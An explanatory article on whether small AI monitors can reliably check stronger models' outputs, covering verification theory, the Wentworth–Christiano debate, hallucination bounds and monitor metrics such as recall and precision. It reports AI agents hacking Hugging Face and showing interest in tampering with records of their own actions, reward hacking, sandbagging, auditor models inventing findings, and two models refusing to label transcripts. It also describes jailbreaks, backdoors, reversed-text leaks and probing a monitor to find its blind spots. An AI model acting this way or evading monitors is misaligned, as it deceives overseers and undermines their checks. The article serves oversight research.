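# When checking an AI's output is easier than producing it: five kinds of harm compared

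## What it means to check an output

Companies that run large language models often have a second model read the first one's output and flag anything that looks wrong. AI safety researchers call this monitoring, or oversight. Much of their hope for it rests on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it, so a weak, cheap model can watch over a strong, expensive one. How far that holds depends on what the second model is looking for.

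Suppose a model summarises a report about a bridge and gives the opening year as 1923, when the year in the report is 1932. A small model that also has the report can find the opening year, compare the two numbers and flag the summary. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model of one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to make this kind of comparison. It slightly outscored a specialised checker seven times its size.

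Suppose the model writes a program of a hundred thousand lines with a flaw that lets an attacker in. There is no sentence a checker can look up to find it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the evidence on a very strong Anthropic model, describes subtle bugs that survived for years in heavily tested software until that model found them. The review acknowledges that earlier models might have found them too if anyone had spent as much money looking. Still, a small model may well miss such a flaw.

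The producer is the model that writes the summary or the program. The monitor is the model or program that reads an output and decides whether to flag it. A small monitor is much cheaper to run and much less capable than the producer. The bridge date is a grounded claim, meaning the checker judges it only against a document it has been given, so it needs no knowledge of bridges.

"This summary has a wrong date" and "this program has a flaw" are existence claims, which one example can prove. Such an example is called a witness, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly, like a quoted passage or an input that triggers the flaw. "This program has no flaw" is an absence claim, which no single example can prove because it covers every case. A monitor that lets an output through is in effect accepting an absence claim.

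The monitor is often smaller than the model it checks, mostly because of money. A company that checks every message with a model as expensive as the one that wrote it may nearly double its bill. Speed also matters, since a user may be waiting for the check to finish. Rao and colleagues add privacy as a reason, because a company can run a small model on its own machines. Human reviewers are even slower than a large model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that experts worked hard to annotate a few thousand outputs for each of their test sets, a number that a deployed system can produce in seconds.

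If a very capable model might mislead people, an equally capable monitor might too. A simpler checker is easier to test and understand. Kumar and colleagues built one around an entailment model, which tests only whether a statement follows from a text. On one set of grounded answers, the checker found 92.7% of the errors, while a language model given the same source found 91.5%. The checker also cited specific evidence for every defect. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, it did barely better than chance.

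### Five kinds of harm

The errors and abuses that people want monitors to catch differ a good deal in who, if anyone, is trying to hide them.

- False claims. The summary gets the bridge's date wrong. Researchers call this hallucination, and the producer errs by accident. It happens even with the source in hand: *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent when summarising a document.
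- Compliance with a harmful request. A user who wants a recipe for a poison asks for it as dialogue in a novel, and the model supplies it. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals in this way is a jailbreak. Here the user is the one hiding something, and can also ask for the answer in a disguised form.
- A planted backdoor in code. A login routine checks passwords correctly but also accepts one fixed phrase that the attacker knows. This is deliberate by definition. An accidental bug can do as much damage, but nobody has worked to make it look innocent.
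- Manipulative persuasion. A sales assistant invents a deadline to hurry a hesitant buyer. The business may have asked for this, or the model may have picked up in training that pressure works, without anyone intending it. In either case it works best when the buyer doesn't notice.
- Leaked data. A support assistant pastes one customer's phone number into a reply to another. Most leaks of this sort are accidents, but an attacker can also trick an assistant into sending out a password with its letters reversed, so that a simple filter won't recognise it.

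An adversarial producer is an AI, or a person steering one, that tries to make a harmful output look harmless. Backdoors always involve an adversarial producer, jailbreaks nearly always do, and persuasion and leaks sometimes do. A monitor's record on accidents is a poor guide to how well it will catch an adversary's outputs, because an adversary can search for the cases it misses.

### How to score a monitor

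A few measures recur in nearly every study of monitors. In an invented example, a monitor reads 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the monitor, and it falls as harm becomes rarer.

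Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless outputs that are not flagged. In the table, balanced accuracy is 87.5%, the average of 80% and 95%. Guessing would score 50%. The small checker of Rao and colleagues scored 78.1% on this measure across a large collection of grounded claims, against 77.4% for the larger checker it was compared with. On claims that required some arithmetic, it got 52.2% right, which is close to guessing.

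Many monitors score each output and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. If three harmful outputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

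Recall on its own can badly mislead. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight inexpensive models only the function containing a known flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found it. A reader then pointed out that the smallest model also reported a flaw in the repaired version. Fort reran the test three times on each version and published results for six models. All six flagged the flawed code every time, but three of them, including the smallest, also flagged the repaired code every time. Those three had 100% recall and a 100% false positive rate, so their flags were worthless on this function. Only one of the six models was right in every run. The test covered a single function, Fort's company sells its own security system, and Fort concedes that the prompt probably nudged the models towards finding something.

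### Where the idea comes from

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is an early paper that explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". It proposes that people rate what an AI system does, that a "reward model" learn from those ratings what people want, and that the system then train against the reward model. This method can extend beyond tasks people can do themselves only if people can judge work they could not have produced, which is why it needs the assumption. The paper makes an exception for bare yes-or-no answers, which are no easier to check than to work out, though checking is usually easier once the answer comes with an explanation.

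Jan Leike, the first of those authors, made the fuller case in December 2022, while at OpenAI, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers about 12 hours in total to assess, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. (That is less impressive than it sounds, since a conference that rejects most papers would see a fair amount of agreement by chance.)

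Leike used this to argue for AI-assisted oversight, in which models help people evaluate other models. A person may struggle to find a bug in a large codebase, but Leike (2023) says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming the bug is much easier once an assistant has supplied a witness, meaning the line at fault and the input that triggers the bug. He also admits in the talk that the assistant might not find every bug, and that it is hard to know when to trust it.

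Leike later applied the idea to monitors that read a deployed model's traffic. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) claims that if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch bad behaviour by a model of similar size. This claim doesn't cover monitors that are smaller than the model they check. In January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that much of a year's research on oversight had brought little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers.

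The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task, because the model can make many attempts and learn from a quick, reliable score on each. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei notes that checking isn't always easier, since checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

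Wei's website example is of limited use for choosing a monitor, because it covers checking that a site works but not checking that it contains nothing harmful. A layperson can click through the site and confirm that the photos load, but clicking is unlikely to reveal that the login page accepts a second password. The wider dispute over when the slogan is true is largely about such cases.

### Three meanings of "easier"

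Researchers now use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how well, or how easily, a system can check something and how well it can produce it. Checking can be easier because it takes less computation, less ability, or less information, and a check may have one of these advantages without the others.

Sudoku is the standard example of a task where checking takes less computation than solving. The solver has to search through many possible grids, whereas the checker looks once at each row, column and box. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes more generally that anyone who can verify an answer can also produce one by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the difference between the two jobs is the computation needed for the search. Checking can still require as much ability as producing, even when it takes less computation. The NeurIPS reviewers spend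 around a hundredth of the authors' time, but they have to understand the field about as well.

A formal proof is written so that a program can check every step. The checking may run for hours, but it requires none of the insight that may have been needed to find the proof. Language models have a similar but looser gap in their knowledge of facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight small open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise the right cure before they could name it. Their recognition was also rather undiscriminating. After being retrained on a new cure, they gave the new answer when asked for one, but still accepted the old one as correct too.

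Checking an output can require information that isn't in it, and people overlook this more easily than the other meanings of checking. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that retrieved three passages to answer a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages did not settle the matter. A judge model that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When given the passages, the same judge immediately flagged the reply because one passage stated a price range. The reply was careful and fluent, and the error could not have been detected from its wording alone.

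Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source document. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The judges' balanced accuracy on grounded claims ranged from 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and from 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Information can also make a check trivial. In Wei's example, anyone with the answer key to a competition maths problem can mark the final answer.

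The date in the bridge summary is easy to check in all three senses, provided that the monitor has the report. A monitor looking for a planted backdoor may have every line of the program and still lack the ability to see what the lines do together, or the computation to follow every path through them. If running the code could set off the harm, the monitor may also have to check it without running it. Leike raised this case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, and thought that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

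## What theory says about when checking is easier

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem takes, has an exact version of the claim that checking is easier than producing. It covers problems whose answers come with a witness, which is evidence that a program can check quickly. Many of the things people want a monitor to rule out come with no such witness.

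### Witnesses and the classes P, NP and coNP

In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and three billion users form more than 10^2,200 such groups. But if a colleague hands over a list of 300 names, which serves as the witness, a computer can check it almost at once by looking up 44,850 pairs of people.

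P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is the problem of deciding whether a network contains a group of mutual friends of a given size. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, then wherever a program can check a witness quickly, some program can also find one quickly.

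For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has a short witness. An example is "Is this network free of any such group?" A single list of names proves a no, but nobody knows a short witness for a yes, which would have to rule out every group. Most theorists think that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some claims of absence have no short witness. This remains a conjecture, since a proof would also settle P versus NP.

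Other absence claims do have a witness. If three countries on a map all border each other, pointing to them is enough to show that the map can't be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. A machine-checked proof is a witness of the same kind.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he was convinced the two classes differ but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains this as the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, concerning how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the two companies refuted a stronger conjecture about how slow the search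 for a solution must be, then raised it a point after the new proofs. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was "not far".

Someone choosing a monitor doesn't need to wait for a proof of whether P equals NP. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing programs work well enough on the problems people care about. P and NP describe how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with their size, while a monitor only has to check particular outputs of a particular size.

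### A check with a countable saving

The work that checking saves is easy to count when the task is multiplying two large matrices, or square tables of numbers. If each matrix has n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes n^3 multiplications, which is 10^12 for n = 10,000.

Suppose a producer claims that an n × n matrix C is the product of A and B. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that a checker can test this claim without multiplying A by B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. Each of these three products takes n^2 multiplications, so one trial takes 3n^2, or 3 × 10^8 for n = 10,000.

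If C is wrong, each trial detects the error with a chance of at least one half. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong. With the other entries of r fixed, switching its jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in row i by a nonzero amount, so that difference can be zero for at most one of the two settings. The chance that twenty independent trials all miss the error is at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty trials take 6 × 10^9 multiplications, about 170 times fewer than the schoolbook product.

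For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, and so catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible lists for r expose it.

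"C has no wrong entry" is an absence claim about a hundred million numbers, yet twenty trials can check it with at most about one chance in a million of missing an error, because a single wrong entry makes at least half of all possible trials fail. The guarantee also holds against an adversarial producer, as long as the producer commits to C before the checker picks r. A producer that knew r in advance could put its errors in the columns where r is zero, and every trial would miss them.

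The schoolbook method is not the fastest way to multiply matrices, so a stricter comparison uses the best possible method. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the number of steps to about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reached about n^2.371. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. By that result, the best method takes roughly n^2.25 steps, while Freivalds' check takes about n^2. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, in which case producing the answer would have taken nearly as few steps as checking it.

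So the gap between producing and checking is proven here, whereas for NP it is still a conjecture. The proven gap is modest, though. According to Maier, the proof also shows that for each size n, any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 5 × 10^8, fewer than the twenty trials take. This lower bound exceeds the number needed for twenty trials only when n passes about 200 million. At ordinary sizes the check takes far less work than the schoolbook method, but no theorem rules out an undiscovered method that would take less work than the check.

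### Where the advantage disappears

Freivalds' check works because an error shows up in many of the possible random tests, whereas a planted backdoor can be set to show up on only one input. If the attacker's phrase in a login routine has twelve lower-case letters, each random guess of that form has about one chance in 10^17 of matching it. The phrase is a very short witness, but its shortness helps little if the monitor has to find it unaided.

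Checking can become harder than producing when the producer chooses the problem as well as the answer. Anyone can multiply two primes, such as 10,007 and 10,009, to get 100,160,063. But there is no known general way for someone who sees only the result to tell whether it is the product of exactly two primes without looking for the factors. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method finishes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The two primes are a witness, so the check becomes easy again if the producer reveals them, but a producer with something to hide will withhold them.

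The RSA encryption system relies on factoring being difficult, which nobody has proved. On 1 December, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that rumours of a break in RSA were false. The next day, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A British official confirmed a valid new discovery but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The example of the two primes therefore depends on what people can do at present, which may change.

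Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that a filter with fewer computing resources than the model it guards cannot catch everything harmful.

### Wentworth and Christiano on the slogan

The best-known dispute over whether checking is easier than producing took place in 2022 between two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano. Christiano had helped develop methods for training AI systems on human ratings, and much of his work assumes that people can delegate tasks to AI and check the results.

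Wentworth argued that people who say checking is easier than producing tend to be thinking of problems in NP, which by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. Their claim then amounts to saying that checking is easier than producing wherever checking is easy. His counterexample was programs that halt, meaning programs that eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word will do. Checking whether a program halts is harder in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly for every possible program.

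Christiano replied that this compares an easy case of producing with the worst cases of checking. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall may get one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, which would take a very precise instrument to check, but they can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts, and gets one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, can ask for a plainer one.

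For a monitor, this means flagging whatever it can't follow. The policy works well if the producer can easily supply something simpler, as it usually can with a program that halts. If the job needs complicated code, the policy produces many false positives. It also misses outputs that look clear but aren't.

Wentworth accepted the point about borderline cases but considered them a side issue. He thought checking is hard because the property has to hold for every input, while an adversary looks for one where it fails. Such an adversary is searching for work that the checker will wrongly judge to be good, so the checker won't think to send it back.

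Christiano agreed that the attacker has an advantage, since an attacker can put all its effort into one hiding place while a defender has to cover them all. He responded by applying the slogan a second time. He argued that telling whether code has a security flaw is extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of one is quite easy in practice. People will have AI systems to search for flaws, so confirming them is what matters for delegation. (Leike later made much the same argument about bugs in large codebases.) Christiano asked critics for an example of a flaw that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out.

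Another participant objected that this never establishes the claim the user wants. An AI reports a flaw, a programmer fixes it, the AI reports another, and so on, but nobody ever learns that no flaws remain. Wentworth added that people would seldom notice the examples Christiano was asking for even if they were common, because recognising one requires the same check that failed. As indirect evidence, he cited jury trials, where juries are unreliable even though lawyers expose the faults in each other's arguments. A third participant thought juries might be unreliable for other reasons, and Christiano left the discussion there.

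Christiano seems right that most flaws are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. This supports using a small monitor only if something else searches for the flaws. A weak model can run the input that triggers a bug and watch the program fail, but it needs a searcher that can find what the producer hid. If the searcher finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how good the searcher is. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, relies on the same division of labour.

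Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to whether checking is generally easier than producing. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Companies have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice, and he expects safety research done by AI to go wrong in the same way. One commenter replied that enough effort will turn up faults in anything. On that view, the useful comparison is between the effort of checking a thing and the effort of making it, and people clearly gain a great deal from buying goods they could not have made.

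The discussion under the post includes two cases that fit badly into complexity theory. A shopper who wants the fridge that best serves their own long-term values can't write down a test that the right fridge would pass. Someone who hires a contractor to write code could in principle demand a formal proof that the code does its job, but specifying that job formally may take as much work as writing the code. Another commenter answered that choosing a fridge isn't a hard computational problem, because nobody has stated it precisely enough to make it a computational problem. That seems correct, and it also applies to some of the harms that monitors look for. For example, complexity theory can't help determine whether a sales pitch is manipulative until somebody has written down what counts as manipulation.

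According to another comment, producing can be easier than checking because people who write code can stay within the techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever techniques the code uses.

### When a producer's ignorance becomes error

For facts, the gap between checking and producing depends mostly on knowledge and less on computation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They begin their explanation of such errors by comparing producing statements with judging them.

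They treat every plausible text as either valid or an error, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Their result concerns a base model, which has learned to imitate the training text but has had no further training in how to behave:

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the chance that a text the model produces is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the same model misjudges when it serves as a checker. ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid".) Half of the texts in this test come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model counts as accepting a text if it assigns the text a probability above 1/|E|.
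- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Of all the texts that the checker would accept, δ is the difference between how often the model produces one and how often the training distribution does.

In an invented example, the training distribution consists of true statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally common. With 365 possible dates, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. The model has memorised 500 of the birthdays and spreads its guesses for the other 500 people evenly over the year.

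As a checker, this model accepts the 500 true statements it has memorised. It gives every other statement a probability of zero or 1/365,000, both below the threshold of 1/364,000, so it rejects them all. It judges every false statement correctly and gets half of the true ones wrong. True statements make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.25. The accepted statements make up half of the training distribution and half of the model's output, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.25 − 0.003 − 0, or about 0.497. The model's actual error rate is half of 364/365, or about 0.499.

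The same ignorance leads to an error rate of 25% in judging and nearly 50% in producing. A checker that doesn't know when someone was born can reject a random date and will almost always be right, while a producer that has to name a date will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

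The bound gives little support to small monitors, for two reasons. First, the checker in the bound is the producer itself, so the bound implies nothing about how well a smaller model would do. Second, the false statements in the test are random, whereas a monitor has to deal with the ones the producer is likely to write. This makes no difference in the invented example, because the model could catch all its false statements by flagging everything it assigns a low probability. But the producer will assign a high probability to a popular misconception in its training data, and a monitor trained on similar text may well do the same.

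The inequality also shows only that a model that judges badly must produce errors, unless it is badly calibrated. A model that judges well may still produce them. But errors are not inevitable once training goes beyond imitation. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

### When a detector sees only true statements

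Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite result in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their setting, detecting false output can be impossible even though producing true output is possible.

The setup is a game between an adversary and a detector. Both start with a list of candidate worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it (formally, a "language"). The adversary secretly picks one world as the real one and reveals its true statements one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. The detector can test whether any given statement belongs to a given world, and whether it is among the outputs of the model under inspection. After each new statement, the detector guesses whether all of the model's outputs are true. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

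The first theorem is that a detector can succeed for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same true statements. Learning theorists call that task language identification and have known since the 1960s that it is often impossible.

Suppose, for example, that the model outputs every whole number, and that either all of them are "true" or all but one are. The model errs only if there is an exception. However many true numbers the detector has received, one it hasn't received may be false or may come later. If the detector declares the model free of errors, the adversary can hold back a number that hasn't appeared. If the detector then changes its mind, the adversary reveals that number and holds back another, and can keep the detector switching for ever.

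Other lists of worlds cause no trouble. If the true statements are the multiples of some unknown number, the greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far eventually settles on it. (Karbasi and colleagues give the multiples as a case where detection is impossible. That is a slip, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

The proof turns a detector into a learner. The learner discards any candidate world that lacks a statement already revealed as true. This eliminates every wrong candidate except those that contain the whole real world plus some falsehoods. The learner then runs the detector on each candidate, treating it as a model's output, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains falsehoods. The learner names the earliest candidate on the list that passes both tests, and in time this is the right one.

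In the second theorem, the adversary goes through all statements and labels each one true or false. Detection is then possible for every list of worlds. The detector checks whether each statement labelled false is among the model's outputs. If it finds one that is, it declares that the model errs. Until then, it declares that the model doesn't.

If the model errs, the list will eventually include a labelled falsehood that the model produces. This proves that the model errs, and the detector is right from then on. If the model never errs, the detector is right from the start, but no finite part of the list can confirm this. Karbasi and colleagues set no limit on how long such a falsehood may take to appear or how much computing the detector uses. They take the theorem as support for training detectors on errors that experts have labelled. That seems reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show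 how many labels a real detector would need.

The work of Kalai and colleagues does not contradict this, partly because the checker in Kalai's paper receives labelled errors, as in Karbasi's second theorem, while the impossibility applies to detectors that receive only true statements. The checkers also have different tasks. Kalai's judges one statement at a time and may be wrong some of the time, while Karbasi's has to settle an absence claim, namely whether a model's entire output, which may be infinite, is free of falsehoods.

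"Producing" also means different things in the two papers. For Kalai and colleagues, a producer has to imitate the whole spread of its training text, including birthdays it has seen once or never. Karbasi and colleagues compare detection with an earlier result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which a producer only has to keep coming up with new true statements. For every list of infinite worlds, such a producer can do this by sticking to safe statements, like the programmer who uses only familiar techniques. So producing is easier than checking if the producer may choose what to talk about and the checker has to vouch for everything, but the producer loses that choice when a user asks a particular question.

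### Four questions to ask of any harm

The theory suggests what to find out about each kind of harm before relying on a small monitor, but it doesn't rank the harms.

1. Does a bad output have a short witness? If so, a small monitor can probably confirm it, but someone has to find it first, and the search may need a much stronger model. Where there is no agreed test of what makes an output bad, as with the best fridge, nothing can serve as a witness.

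2. Is the harm visible in the text? "Only two seats left at this price" reads the same whether it is true or invented. A phone number looks the same in a reply to its owner as in a reply to a stranger. A stronger monitor that reads only the reply has the same problem.

3. Does the checker need knowledge it lacks? Sometimes the operator can supply it, as with the report about the bridge. If not, the monitor has to have learned it in training, and small models have usually learned less. A monitor that knows little chemistry may pass a list of steps that a chemist would recognise at once.

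4. Is anyone hiding it? If so, the monitor's record on accidents is a poor guide. Freivalds' check withstands an adversary because the checker makes its random choice after the producer has committed to an answer. A monitor that applies the same fixed rule to every output offers no such protection, and someone who can query it often enough may learn what it misses.

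## Measuring whether a monitor works

The answers to those four questions suggest where a small monitor might do well. To find out whether a particular monitor does, its operator has to test it on outputs that people have already judged. A monitor can pass this test easily and still be of little use in practice, mostly because real traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful outputs than the test does.

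### The procedure

The operator first writes the harm as a yes-or-no question, precise enough that two people reading the same output would usually agree on the answer. The wording can change the result a good deal. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to count how many of the agents had shown interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a share of at least 20%, based on a classifier that seems to have applied the question narrowly. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%.

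Next, the operator collects outputs and has people label them. METR (2025) did this for MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) working on software and research problems. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 transcripts by hand and judged 1,014 of them harmless. METR presumed the other 8,229 were harmless but expected about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so it left them out when it tested its monitors. Even a flawless monitor would have flagged the mislabeled transcripts, and could have appeared to have a false positive rate of about 6%.

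The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, as Fort's rerun on the repaired FreeBSD code showed. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for bad behaviour. When early versions were rewarded for finding something concerning, or for identifying a behaviour the researchers had planted, they learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Rosu and Wang had to mix in models with nothing planted to keep false positives low.

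The operator then decides what false positive rate it can tolerate on ordinary traffic. METR settled on about 5%, based on how many runs its evaluations produce and how much time its researchers have to read the flagged ones. To find the threshold, the operator has the monitor score the harmless outputs and picks the score that only 5% of them exceed. This can fail if the scores are too coarse. METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10, but most of them rarely used the numbers in between. If a monitor gives 8% of harmless outputs a 10, its false positive rate will be at least 8% unless it flags nothing.

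Finally, the operator reports recall at that false positive rate. At 5%, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and 78% of sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

### Why a high score can mislead

The best AUROCs in METR's tests were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. These look better than the corresponding detection rates of 87% and 78% because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including impractical ones at which the monitor would flag a third of all harmless outputs.

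Suppose 5% of harmless outputs, perhaps crime fiction and security manuals, score higher than every harmful output, and the other 95% score lower than all of them. The monitor's AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% has to set the threshold among the scores of the crime fiction and manuals. Every harmful output scores below that threshold, so recall is zero.

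Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a monitor judges correctly, is misleading when harm is rare. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. Many benchmarks avoid this by making about half their examples harmful. Recall and the false positive rate can still be measured fairly this way, but precision looks much higher than it would be when harm is rare.

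### When harm is rare

On a benchmark where half the outputs are harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct in 99% of its flags.

If the monitor then reads a million outputs in deployment, and one in 10,000 is harmful, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful outputs. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of 0.94%. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours, or 21 forty-hour weeks.

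In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Precision is 50% when false alarms equal catches, which requires f = rb / (1 − b). Here that is 0.95 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or about 0.0095%, one false alarm for every 10,500 or so harmless outputs. The monitor's false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 105. Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful outputs with the same 1% false positive rate would have a precision of only 0.99%.

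| False positive rate | False alarms per million outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 50% |

The table uses 95% recall throughout, which is optimistic because raising the threshold to reduce false positives normally lowers recall too. Very low false positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below 0.0095%, an operator would need to run it on about 31,500 harmless outputs with no false alarms. With the 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts in MALT, an operator could at best show that the rate is below about 0.3%.

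METR can work with a 5% false positive rate because it reads far fewer outputs and expects a larger share of them to be bad. If 50 runs in 1,000 involved reward hacking, its best monitor would correctly flag about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 48 others, which a small team can read in a few days.

Whether a precision of 1% is acceptable also depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If the monitor blocks them, it blocks about a hundred harmless outputs for every harmful one. If it sends them to a stronger checker, that checker has to review only 1% of all outputs, and the small monitor has missed only 5 of the 100 harmful ones.

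### The MALT transcripts, tested again

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with newer models (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). They compared GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, both of which METR had used, with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the comparison fair. An operator should count a monitor's refusal to read something as a miss, unless the system treats refusals as flags.

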